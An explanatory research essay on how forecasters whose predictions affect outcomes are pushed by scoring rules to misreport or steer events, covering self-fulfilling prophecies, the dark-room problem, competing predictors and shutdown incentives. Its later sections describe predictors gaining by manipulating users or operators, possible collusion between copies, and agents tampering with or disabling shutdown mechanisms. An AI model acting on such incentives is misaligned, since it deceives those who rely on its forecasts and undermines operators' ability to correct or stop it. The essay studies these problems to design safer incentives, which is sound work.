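In this example the forecaster can do better still by misreporting. If it announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run becomes 0.946 and its expected score is 0.892. The best low forecast is about 0.03, which makes the chance of a run about 0.08 and gives an expected score of 0.844. So a forecaster free to report anything would announce the run. The rule treats a run and its absence alike, as the defenders of the goal-free view point out, and it scores accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 equally. Announcing a run scores higher here because depositors respond more strongly to changes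 in an alarming forecast than in a reassuring one.

The best report here has two faults. It misstates the chance as 1 when it is 0.946. It also selects the outcome, because the forecaster could have reported 0.1 and the bank would probably have stayed safe.

The newspaper could detect misreporting by comparing the forecasts with how often runs occurred. If the forecaster reports that a run is certain, a single month without one reveals the error. Smaller errors take longer to detect. If the forecaster reports 0.65 and the true chance is 0.6125, the error would exceed twice the standard error only after about 675 monthly forecasts, or 56 years.

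No record of accuracy could reveal that a predictor was selecting among fixed points. If a predictor in the bank-run example always forecast 0.9, runs would occur in nine months out of ten and its record would be perfectly calibrated. The newspaper could not tell from that record that a forecast of 0.1 would also have been right. Perdomo proves that accurate social predictions can always be achieved efficiently, however the predictions affect the data, but also shows that they are often undesirable.

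Selection can also raise the score much more than misreporting can. A predictor that always reports 0.9 scores 0.30 higher than one that always reports 0.6. About a dozen months of data from each would be enough to detect this difference, compared with the 80,000 months needed to distinguish 0.65 from 0.6 in the straight-line case. This assumes that training compares the two predictors, which some procedures never do.

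Asking only questions with a single accurate answer might avoid selection. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post on the same results, objected that a forecast of tomorrow's sunrise is accurate but not a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the sun would have risen anyway. The person who replied accepted that "self-fulfilling prophecy" should perhaps require at least two possible fixed points, or points close to being fixed points, and suggested that a question with only one such point is probably safer.

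A report can be close to accurate and still far from any fixed point, as another example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows. Suppose that the only fixed point is 0.8. For any forecast above 0.8, the chance of a run stays at 0.8, and below that it falls by 0.97 points for each point the forecast falls. If the newspaper prints 0, the chance of a run drops to 0.024. Under the quadratic rule, the accurate report of 0.8 scores 0.68, while the report of 0 scores about 0.95 and is the best available. The report of 0 is wrong by only 2.4 percentage points, even though it makes the chance of a run almost 78 points lower than the accurate report would.

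## Would a system that minimises prediction error seek an unchanging world?

Philosophers and neuroscientists have debated a similar problem about animals, called the dark room problem. According to predictive processing, a theory of how the mind works, the brain's core aim is to minimise the error in its predictions of what it will sense. Sensations in a dark, silent room are easy to predict, so an animal with that aim should apparently find such a room and stay there, yet real animals leave to eat, play and explore. A good answer to this problem might also apply to a forecaster that scores better when the bank is easier to predict.

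*What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces the idea to the mathematician David Mumford. In 1992, Mumford remarked that the cortex seems to strive for a state of perfect prediction, which he compared to Nirvana. He did not intend this as an objection.

Hunger explains why an animal would leave an unchanging room to look for food only if the animal has some reason to avoid hunger besides prediction error. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) points out that hunger is easy to predict. It quotes Klein's remark that someone lying still with closed eyes could predict the signals perfectly well, since the hunger will grow until the person dies.

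### Surprisal and free energy

The theory's most mathematical version measures error by surprisal. If *o* is what the creature senses and *m* is its model of the world, the surprisal is

−ln p(o | m)

Surprisal is the logarithmic loss from the bank-run forecasts. An observation the model gave a probability of 0.8 has a surprisal of 0.22, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6.

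A creature usually cannot calculate its surprisal directly, because it would have to add up every hidden cause that could have produced the observation. It can instead work with variational free energy, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, describe as an upper bound on surprisal. Let *x* be the hidden cause and Q(x) the creature's current belief about it. Then

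F = E[ln Q(x) − ln p(o, x)] = −ln p(o) + KL(Q(x) ‖ p(x | o))

The expectation is over Q. The KL term measures how far the creature's belief is from the correct belief given the observation, and it is zero when the two match.

Suppose a mouse believes there is a 10% chance that a cat is nearby. Its model gives a rustling sound a probability of 0.8 if there is a cat and 0.1 if there isn't, so the overall probability of a rustle is 0.17. If the mouse hears a rustle and keeps its old belief, its free energy is 2.09. If it correctly updates its probability of a cat to 47%, its free energy falls to 1.77, the surprisal of a rustle. No further change of belief about the cat can reduce the free energy.

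The mouse can still change what it hears. Its model gives silence a probability of 0.83, so moving somewhere quiet would lower its surprisal to 0.19. A creature can thus reduce its error by revising its beliefs or by changing its input. Over time it can also revise its model, as when a mouse living among dry leaves comes to expect rustling. The dark room problem arises because changing the input lowers its error even when the creature learns nothing and gets nothing it needs.

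### A creature that expects food and movement

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, Karl Friston, developed the free-energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping their free energy low. He replies that critics have confused two quantities. The entropy of the input, H(s), measures how much the input varies, and a dark room does minimise it. Living things instead minimise average surprisal given their model, H(s | m), and an animal whose model predicts light, food and company will find a dark room surprising.

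An unchanging world can still produce high prediction error if the model gives it a low probability. If a model gives light surroundings a probability of 0.99 and darkness 0.01, its log loss is 4.6 at every moment of permanent darkness and 0.01 at every moment of permanent light. For this reason, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) calls the dark room problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means.

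But the creature in this example still ends up in an unchanging world. Suppose its model gives light a probability of 0.7 and darkness 0.3. If it divides its time in those proportions, its average surprisal is 0.61. If it never leaves the light, the average is 0.36. When the model is fixed and scores each moment separately, the creature minimises its average surprisal by staying forever in whichever state the model gives the highest probability. Friston answers that animals evolved in a changing world, so their models predict that they will wander. Such a model must assign probabilities to whole sequences of states and give staying still a low probability.

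Sun and Firestone ask why the creature should act on such an expectation when it could drop it. A thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can remove the error by finding water or by predicting that they won't drink, which may be easier. Defenders can reply that some predictions are impossible to revise. But people forgo water during a religious fast or a hunger strike, or when they learn that it is unsafe. If we add an exception for each case, the prediction only describes what people do and doesn't explain why they do it.

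The reply is also compatible with very different behaviours. In the 2012 conversation, Thornton imagines robots that film football matches and minimise surprisal under different models. When a pink blob appears in the picture, a robot that considers blobs normal does nothing. One that expects texture finds a tartan flag to look at. One that understands football recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees. All three follow the same principle, so it predicts very little until someone specifies the model.

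Friston answers that natural selection specifies the model, because only models suited to their environment survive. Some creatures, such as cave animals, do suit dark places. He accepts that this claim is a tautology like "the fit survive". Sun and Firestone think this leaves the theory with a dilemma like the one Noam Chomsky posed for behaviourism, which explained behaviour by reinforcement. When an activity had no visible reward, behaviourists said that people reinforced themselves. Similarly, "we leave dark rooms because we predict that we will" is either false or so flexible that it could explain anything.

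*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020), a published reply, tries to explain which predictions lead to action. Each prediction has a precision, which is the brain's confidence in it. Some predictions about the body, such as adequate blood sugar, have high precision from birth. Others gain it through habit or from other people, and a hunger striker's political commitments can temporarily outrank the prediction of being fed. The higher a prediction's precision, the more likely it is to lead to action rather than be revised in response to evidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that the theory makes testable predictions once researchers have specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations.

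Sun and Firestone responded in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) by adding an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that every bodily prediction comes true. People would still want to leave. If their optimistic predictions also include seeing friends and going for walks, Sun and Firestone argue, then those predictions are a list of the person's desires, and predictive processing was supposed to explain behaviour without desires. Klein likewise writes in *Predictive Processing* (2020) that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals".

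Pessimistic predictions are a further difficulty for the idea that confident predictions always tend to fulfil themselves. People can evidently make a confident prediction and then work to prove it wrong. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to prevent it, and someone who expects the stock market to crash doesn't usually try to crash it.

### A value for information

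The other main reply is that leaving the room increases error now but reduces it later. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, base this on expected free energy, which applies to plans. For a plan π, it is

G = E[−ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

Here p̃(o) is a distribution that gives high probability to the observations the creature prefers, not a forecast of what it will observe. The first term therefore penalises plans that lead to unwanted observations. The second term is the expected information gain, which is how much the creature expects its observations to change its beliefs about hidden states. Because G subtracts this gain, a creature that minimises G values learning.

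Suppose the mouse is in a dark room and knows that there is food behind one of two doors, each equally likely. It chooses the action with the lower total, which is the preference term minus the information gained. Let the preference term be 0.5 for staying and 1.0 for looking, because the corridor is cold. Looking would reveal where the food is, a gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. The total is then 0.31 for looking and 0.5 for staying, so the mouse looks. Once it knows which door is right, looking again gains nothing, so the total for looking rises to 1.0 and the mouse stays. Curiosity gets the mouse out of the room once, but we would have to change its preferences to keep it out.

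Sun and Firestone make the related point that people replay favourite songs and reread poems they know by heart. They also object that the reply leaves the length of the long run unspecified, so it could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. Seth and colleagues concede that the approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for generating testable hypotheses, not a hypothesis itself.

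Seth and colleagues write that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics, but three of these four researchers had argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that it does not follow simply from minimising free energy into the future. Ordinary free energy uses the creature's belief after an observation, Q(x | o), which expected free energy replaces with the belief before it, Q(x | π). This substitution subtracts the information gain. Millidge and colleagues find that without it, the natural extension of free energy discourages exploration. They propose a different objective, the divergence between the predicted future and the desired one, which rewards exploration.

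So a creature can minimise error and be curious, but only if its objective contains the right term. Klein (2018) is more critical of all these replies, arguing that they are either empirically inadequate or too hard to compute, and that the free-energy principle avoids the problem only by becoming an idealised model that is literally false.

### Machines that minimise surprise

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to minimise surprisal. They trained its policy, which chooses actions, alongside a density model, which estimates how likely each state of the environment is. After every action, the density model gives the new state a probability based on the states already visited in that episode, and the policy receives the logarithm of this probability as its reward. The program then refits the density model with the new state included. Over many episodes, reinforcement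 learning adjusts the policy to increase its total reward.

In Tetris, blocks keep arriving and fill the board unless the player clears complete rows. A chaotic pile looks different at every step. After 3,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and did not lose, matching an agent trained on the game's own reward. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it.

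These agents did seek an unchanging world, but in turbulent surroundings they had to act to get one. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games, where little happens until the player acts and an agent can easily keep surprise low. Compared with random play, SMiRL reduced the entropy of visited states in Tetris by 11.9 on their measure, while a novelty-seeking agent raised it by only 1.5 because random play was already chaotic. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL reduced it by only 2.9 and the novelty-seeker raised it by 17.2.

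Another environment resembles the choice between staying in the dark room and leaving it. Enemies pursue the agent through a haunted house with one safe room, and the doors leading there move between episodes. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the safe room. With an added bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on for much less later. The search was worthwhile under the surprise-minimising reward alone, but the agent needed the bonus to discover this during training.

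Agents that seek surprise fail in the opposite way. An agent rewarded for its own prediction error can do well by watching something random. Even the best possible forecast of a fair coin has an expected surprisal of 0.69 nats on every toss, so the agent keeps earning reward when there is nothing left to learn. Berseth and colleagues observe that a novelty-seeking agent in an unstable world is satisfied with watching things change. In their experiments, such agents built increasingly varied piles in Tetris instead of clearing rows, and threw the humanoid off the cliff. Methods that reward learning progress avoid this problem, because progress on a fair coin soon stops. The information term in expected free energy also avoids it if the agent already knows that the coin is fair.

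### When the comparison applies to an AI predictor

An AI predictor is in the creature's position only if its output affects what it later has to predict and its training rewards it for that effect. A predictor trained on records of past bank runs meets neither condition.

SMiRL's density model meets only the condition about influence. Its parameters affect which states the agent visits next, because the policy uses them to choose actions. But refitting takes the visited states as given and finds the parameters that would have made them most probable. Although the density model and the policy both improve the same log probability, only the policy gets credit for steering the agent towards states that are easy to predict, and only the policy learns to clear rows. The experiments therefore do not show that a system whose only output is a forecast would learn to control anything.

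Both conditions would hold if the newspaper chose among saved versions of its predictor by the scores of their published forecasts, which could favour a version that made the bank easier to predict. (Whether being switched off would count as having no error depends on how the developers score a missing forecast.)

The replies to the dark room problem are not much help here, because they give the creature preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes explicit that what counts as the minimum of free energy depends on whether the modeller assumes preferences, and that prior preferences get the creature out of the dark room. The SMiRL experiments show how easily such preferences can enter through a model. When Berseth and colleagues filled the density model in advance with pictures of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its Tetris blocks into a checkerboard.

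A goal-free predictor is meant to have no such preferences. Developers could make it "expect" banks to stay open, in the way an animal expects to be fed, but it would then prefer that outcome. Its probabilities would also no longer be honest forecasts, because one number cannot represent both how likely a bank run is and how undesirable it would be. Making the predictor value information would create a different problem, because it could learn a great deal about depositors by publishing an alarming forecast and recording their response.

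## Can a different scoring rule remove the incentive?

Developers who do not want to give the predictor preferences about banks can still choose its scoring rule. The error in the best report depends on how much expected score an honest forecaster gains when the chances shift, divided by how much a small misreport lowers the expected score. The scoring rule determines both quantities, so Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether some rule could make the ratio as small as the developers like.

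### Exponential rules for yes-or-no questions

With two outcomes, such a rule exists. The proof of their Theorem 5 uses an exponential rule, which up to a constant factor is

S(p, y) = e^(Kp) · (1/K + y − p)

The developers choose *K*, and the rule is strictly proper for any positive value. As the report rises, the gain from a shift and the penalty for a misreport grow at the same rate. Their ratio is always 1/*K*, so the error is at most the slope of the response divided by *K*. In the straight-line bank example with a slope of 0.5, the best report under the quadratic rule was 1, 20 points too high. With *K* at 50, the best report is 0.62 and the resulting chance of a run is 0.61.

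The exponential rule can make the report nearly accurate without removing the influence incentive. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each prove accurate. An honest forecaster's expected score is e^(Kq)/K, where q is the chance of a run, so the score rises as a run becomes more likely. With *K* at 50, the best report is about 0.93 and the resulting chance is about 0.92, so the forecaster is nearly honest but still makes a run very likely. Swapping the labels "run" and "no run" would move the best report to about 0.09. This would be better for the bank, but only because the developers had built a preference for calm into the score. A symmetric version, with penalties that grow in both directions from one half, would score 0.1 and 0.9 equally but still rank both above 0.6.

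The rule is also impractical. With *K* at 50, the same small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,200 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may be much worse at predicting probabilities near one half. A human expert in the same position would be like someone staking millions of dollars on some forecasts and a few cents on others.

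Their Theorem 6 shows that every proper rule with a tight enough limit on the error has this defect. The gain from shifting the probability is at least the sum of all the misreporting penalties between the current probability and the one where an honest forecaster scores worst. To keep the error small, the penalty at each probability must be a large multiple of that sum, so the penalties grow exponentially. If developers want errors below a tenth of a percentage point for every response with a slope of up to 0.5, the theorem's formula implies that the penalty for misreporting by about a quarter of a percentage point must vary by a factor of at least 650 million between probabilities of one quarter and three quarters. For errors of up to one percentage point, the formula gives a factor below 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out a milder rule at that tolerance.

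### Why three outcomes are harder

Suppose the newspaper asks whether the bank will stay open, suffer a run or be bought by a rival. By Theorem 7, for any given amount of influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can prevent.

With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle. An honest forecaster's expected score forms a bowl-shaped surface above it, with contour lines joining forecasts that score equally. The proof constructs a case in which the true probabilities respond to the report, so that moving the report sideways, along a contour, moves them uphill towards a better score. To deter this, the rule would have to penalise sideways misreports heavily, which requires contours that bend sharply. But a contour that encloses a circle of fixed size cannot bend sharply where it touches the circle, so there is always a stretch where the penalty for moving sideways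 is small. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so there is no sideways direction.

The theorem still applies to a question split into three yes-or-no questions if one predictor earns the total score and its probabilities must add up to 1, because the sum of three proper scores is also proper.

When influence is slight, the theorem's proof rules out only error guarantees below about 0.013 times the sensitivity of the response. The quadratic rule guarantees an error of at most about 0.82 times the sensitivity, so a much better rule might still exist.

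### Paying for a clean audit

Chan adds an auditor who is more likely to catch a forecaster the further its report is from the event's probability before the report had any effect. In the bank example with a slope of 0.5, suppose the expected fine equals the squared distance between the report and 0.6. The best report under the Brier rule then falls from 1 to 0.65, and a fine ten times larger lowers it to 0.605. No fine lowers it to exactly 0.6, because a very small lie carries almost no risk of being caught and still makes the outcome a little more predictable.

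Chan therefore drops the proper rule and pays the forecaster a constant amount, minus any fine. The payment no longer depends on whether the run happens, so the influence incentive disappears. However, the forecast may still mislead readers. In Chan's election example, the auditor is satisfied with a report of 0.8, but publishing it keeps some supporters at home and lowers the favourite's chance to about 0.69.

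The result relies on an auditor who can recognise a wrong forecast. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true probability, in which case a constant payment gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the true probability. Chan also finds it unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

Sometimes a forecast affects the outcome only through one person's decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A predictor scores best by reporting exactly 70%, because the patient then goes without the extra care and the actual risk of 90% is fairly close to the forecast.

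The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each choice it might make. Neither forecast can then change the probability it describes. But as *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains, the hospital will observe only the outcome of the choice it makes, so an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer ensures honesty.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a predictor can raise its expected score by lying about an option so that it isn't chosen, and Hudson repeats their example. The numbers could describe a central bank deciding whether to lend to a troubled bank, which has a 0.5 chance of surviving with the loan and 0.25 without it. If the predictor reports both chances honestly, the central bank lends, and the expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the predictor instead claims that the chance with the loan is only 0.2, the central bank doesn't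 lend, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The forecast for not lending is accurate, and the false forecast for lending is never tested. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with one predictor and a decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

One way to remove the incentive is to make the decision partly random. If lending looks better, the central bank could lend with 99% probability and refuse with 1%, then divide the predictor's score by the probability of whichever choice it made. The predictor's expected score is then the sum of the expected ordinary scores for both forecasts, so it gains nothing by steering the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder, 2014) shows that a scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every option only if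 every option has some chance of being chosen.

This removes the incentive to influence the decision, but only if the central bank actually refuses the loan one time in a hundred. If the bank secretly never takes an option that looks disastrous, the predictor can give a dishonest forecast for that option without being penalized. Rare choices also slow training, since only one decision in a hundred would produce a score that penalizes a dishonest forecast about refusing. Hudson points out that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

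### Giving the predictor a stake

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) let the predictor recommend an action, which the decision-maker then takes. They prove that any rule that rewards the best recommendation amounts to giving or selling the predictor shares in the decision-maker's project.

For example, a share might pay 1 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. A predictor that reports a survival chance of *m* receives *m* shares at a total price of m²/2. If the true chance is *q*, its expected profit is mq − m²/2, which is highest when *m* equals *q*. Honest reporting earns an expected q²/2, which is 0.125 if the central bank lends and about 0.031 if it doesn't. The predictor therefore recommends lending and reports 0.5.

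A scoring rule that removes the incentive can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and its expected value to the decision-maker. A bonus for predicting any other feature of the outcome would favour actions with predictable results. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while a worse action is certain to end badly. With four possible outcomes, an honest forecast under the quadratic rule scores 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

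With the shares, the predictor still has an incentive to influence the outcome, but toward what the decision-maker wants. The predictor is no longer disinterested, because it has a stake in the bank's survival. The decision-maker must also be able to specify what every outcome is worth. Hudson adds that the approach can fail if outcomes change the decision-maker's values or ability to report them, since the predictor might then profit without the decision-maker benefiting. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, none should be able to bet against the project, because an expert who had done so would profit from giving bad advice.

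### Two predictors scored against each other

Hudson's proposal needs no such list of values. Two predictors, A and B, each forecast what would follow from every option. Once the decision-maker has acted and seen the outcome, A receives

A's score − B's score

and B receives the negative of this. Both scores come from the same strictly proper rule, applied to the forecasts for the option taken. If steering the decision makes the outcome easier to predict, both scores improve and the difference doesn't change.

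The decision-maker compares options using the more favourable of the two forecasts for each. Hudson proves (Theorem 2) that in every equilibrium, where neither predictor could gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker chooses the truly best option and both predictors report honestly on it. The proof relies on each predictor having an expected score of exactly zero in equilibrium. If A exaggerated an option enough to get it chosen, B could report honestly on it without changing the choice and expect a positive score. If A understated the best option, B could report honestly on it, get it chosen and also expect a positive score.

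In the central bank example, suppose A reports a 0.2 chance of survival with the loan and B reports the true chance, 0.5. The central bank relies on B's figure and lends. A's expected score is then 0.22 lower than B's.

Subtracting the other predictor's score also helps the newspaper, whose only decision is to publish. If it prints the average of two forecasts and the slope is 0.5, both predictors report the accurate 0.6. A predictor working alone could improve its expected Brier score from −0.24 to −0.20 by reporting 1 instead. But if A reports 1 while B stays at 0.6, the chance of a run rises to 0.7, and the expected scores are −0.30 for A and −0.22 for B. After the subtraction, A expects −0.08, compared with 0 when both report 0.6.

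Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve the result. He concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The rule gives only a weak incentive to be honest about options not taken. Decision-makers who need honest forecasts for those options can choose randomly among the ones they find acceptable, without risking a disastrous one.

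Hudson tested the idea by training networks to forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions, with a simulated user who favoured the actions that looked best. The training deliberately gave the networks credit for their effect on the user's choice. Under an ordinary logarithmic score, the networks became most accurate about the action the user chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. When each network competed with a copy of itself, accuracy rose both for the chosen action and across all actions, and the user's results kept improving.

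In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network reduced the manipulation faster and further than withdrawing credit for influencing the choice. Competition between exact copies worked about as well as withdrawing the credit, which makes sense because the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way.

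The options also have to be specific. If "lend" could mean a large loan or a small one, forecasts could still influence the amount. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can search even a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,000 detailed options would take about ten comparisons.

The theorem assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose B wrongly believes the bank has a 0.4 chance without the loan, while A knows it is 0.25. A would win 0.05 on average if the central bank refused to lend, and nothing if it lent. If the central bank averages the forecasts, which Hudson shows is safe for two equally informed predictors, A can report 0.1 for lending and make refusal look better. This lie would fail if the central bank used the more favourable forecast for each option, because B's honest 0.5 for lending would still count. Hudson's experiments with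 slightly different versions of one network did not produce dishonesty, but a general theorem for unequal information remains future work.

When the forecasts of three or more predictors are averaged, one honest predictor may be unable to change the decision. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) proves that the result still holds if the other predictors can coordinate against a dishonest one.

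A zero-sum score may not prevent collusion among all the predictors. If A and B both report 0.2 for lending, the central bank refuses, and each scores zero, as it would if both were honest. B could gain 0.22 by being the only one to tell the truth, but two copies of one network might each expect the other to answer as it does, in which case neither would expect to gain by switching. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have their own interest in a decision. If both copies had acquired such an interest, the zero-sum score would not penalise them for pursuing it together.

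## Does a predictor score better by staying switched on?

An operator might switch off the newspaper's predictor halfway through the month, perhaps because its forecast looked alarming. Whether the predictor would score better by avoiding shutdown depends on what the developers record for the unfinished episode.

The operator reads the forecast before deciding, so the causal influence diagram contains this path:

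report → operator's decision → score

The report and the bank run also have direct arrows to the score. Even if the forecast cannot affect the run, the path test indicates a possible incentive to affect the operator's decision. The test cannot show whether the predictor would gain from more or fewer interruptions.

Researchers have written very little about interrupted predictors. Most work on interruption concerns agents such as robots, which lose future reward when someone stops them. Recent shutdown tests use language-model agents, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) notes that some of these have tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The closest discussion of predictors is an online comment thread, *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, which covers only part of the question.

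### What to record for an interrupted forecast

Developers have at least four options. They could record a score of zero, or drop the episode and average the rest. They could record a fixed substitute, like the −0.25 that some developers assign to unusable answers. Or they could keep the forecast and still score it at the end of the month.

Zero sounds neutral, but it isn't. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.8 whatever the predictor reports, and an operator who is told *p* switches the predictor off with probability p/2. An honest report of 0.8 therefore leads to an interruption 40% of the time. (This example is invented, and its figures are arithmetic from the scoring formulas, not results from a published study.)

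For a yes-or-no question, the quadratic score is 1 − 2(y − p)². If an interruption scores zero, the expected score is

(1 − p/2) · [0.68 − 2(p − 0.8)²]

An honest report has an expected score of 0.68 if the month runs its course, which happens 60% of the time, so its overall expected score is 0.408. The best report is a probability of about 0.68, which matches the honest score only by coincidence, and its overall expected score is 0.430. It scores better because it understates the risk, so the operator interrupts only 34% of the time.

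Under the Brier rule, the expected score is

−(1 − p/2) · [0.16 + (p − 0.8)²]

The best report is now about 0.87. The predictor does best by overstating the risk, which raises the chance of an interruption to 44%.

When the developers score every forecast, the quadratic and Brier scores favour the same report. If interrupted episodes receive a zero instead, the 1 added in the quadratic score affects whether the predictor gains from interruption. An honest forecaster expects a positive quadratic score, so an interruption lowers its expected score by 0.68. The best possible Brier score is zero, so an interruption raises its expected score by 0.16. The logarithmic score is also never above zero, so it rewards interruption too.

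*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) lists conditions for an AI system that people can correct. Two of them are that the system has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button and no incentive to press the button itself. In the example, the quadratic rule with a zero for interruption violates the first. The Brier rule gives the predictor an incentive to get the operator to press the button, which violates at least the spirit of the second.

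A constant has a larger effect if training adds up scores over many months. With a chance of 0.8 every month, an honest predictor would collect 68 points in 100 months under the quadratic rule and −16 under the Brier rule. Staying on longer raises the first total and lowers the second. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case, in which a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but also earned a bonus for staying alive. In one setting, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

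### Choosing a substitute score

The table shows the best report in the same example for different substitute scores, all on the Brier scale.

| Recorded for an interruption | Best report | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 44% |
| −0.16 | 0.80 | 40% |
| −0.25 | 0.76 | 38% |
| −0.50 | 0.68 | 34% |
| −1 | 0.54 | 27% |

The −0.50 row gives the same best report as before because a Brier score of −0.50 corresponds to a quadratic score of zero. The harshest penalty, which scores an interruption as the worst possible forecast, has the largest effect. Under that penalty, the predictor does best by giving a likely run a probability close to 50%.

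The honest report is the best one only if an interruption scores −0.16, which is what an honest forecaster expects to score in an uninterrupted month. With any other score, a very small misreport can raise the forecaster's overall expected score, because it changes the chance of an interruption while barely lowering the expected score of a completed forecast.

In work on agents, this approach is called utility indifference. *Human Control* (2023) describes it as a carefully tuned compensatory reward that gives an agent no incentive to seek or avoid shutdown. The tuning is difficult for predictors because the right substitute score depends on the chance that the developers are asking the predictor to estimate (it is about −0.05 for a chance of 0.95), so no single number works for every question.

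None of this matters if the interruption is unrelated to the forecast. If power cuts stop the predictor in a random 40% of months, 0.8 remains the best report whichever of the four options the developers choose.

### Dropping interrupted episodes

Leaving an episode out of an average has the same effect as including it with a score equal to the average of the others. Dropping interrupted episodes therefore rewards a predictor for getting interrupted on its harder questions, where it expects to score below average, and for avoiding interruption on easier ones.

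Suppose the chance of a run is 0.5 in half of all months and 0.1 in the rest, and the operator stops the predictor whenever it reports 0.9 or more. An honest predictor averages −0.17 under the Brier rule. A predictor that reports 0.9 in every month when the chance is 0.5, and otherwise reports honestly, averages −0.09 because the months in which it is stopped are never scored. Its scored forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, so the operator would have to examine the unscored months to notice the problem.

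Developers could avoid this by averaging each kind of question separately. In the earlier example, where every month has the same 0.8 chance of a run, dropping episodes leaves 0.8 as the best report. But the scored months may still be unrepresentative. Suppose the operator, who can see withdrawals increasing, stops the predictor in half of the months that would end in a run and in none of the others. Runs then occur in two thirds of the scored months, so the best report falls to 0.67.

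*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* describes an agent with the same fault. The agent can take an action worth 1/2 or one worth 1/3 on average, ignoring discounting. The worse action sometimes leads to a state in which the operator always interrupts, and the developers delete those episodes. In the remaining episodes, the worse action averages 2/3, so the agent learns to prefer it and is interrupted more often.

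In *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, commenters discuss whether training should give the predictor a zero or skip the episode when there is no real score. One commenter worries that many zeros could mislead the predictor so badly that it never learns the right answers. The same commenter has the impression that Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the design, thought a zero was equivalent to skipping the episode or would only slow learning.

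Whether skipping an episode differs from giving it a reward of zero depends on the training method. Policy-gradient methods are a common form of reinforcement learning, and the simplest one adjusts the network in proportion to the reward. A reward of zero then produces no adjustment, just as skipping the episode would, so skipping would create whatever shutdown incentive the zero does. Many practical versions subtract a typical reward first, and in those a reward of zero does change the network.

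### Scoring the forecast anyway

If the developers always score the forecast at the end of the month, the operator's decision whether to switch the predictor off no longer affects its score, so the best report is 0.80 again.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes something similar for robots. In its example, an agent with an ordinary stop button learns to walk out of its way to disable the button, because doing so earns more reward in the long run. With the modified button, the operator moves the real robot during an interruption while the agent's task continues in an internal, virtual world. A predictor doesn't need a virtual world, because its forecast is already complete and the bank will suffer a run or not without further work from the predictor.

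This works only if the interruption doesn't affect the bank. An operator who finds a forecast alarming enough to switch the predictor off might also warn the central bank. The report would then still affect the score, because the operator's decision would influence the run. The predictor could gain from an interruption that made the run easier to predict, even though the developers would score it the same way with or without the interruption.

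### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

Developers can also try to choose a learning algorithm that ignores interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) begin with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider carrying boxes more important.

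"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. To make this possible, the paper treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. The operator forces the agent to take certain actions, and the question is what the agent learns from them.

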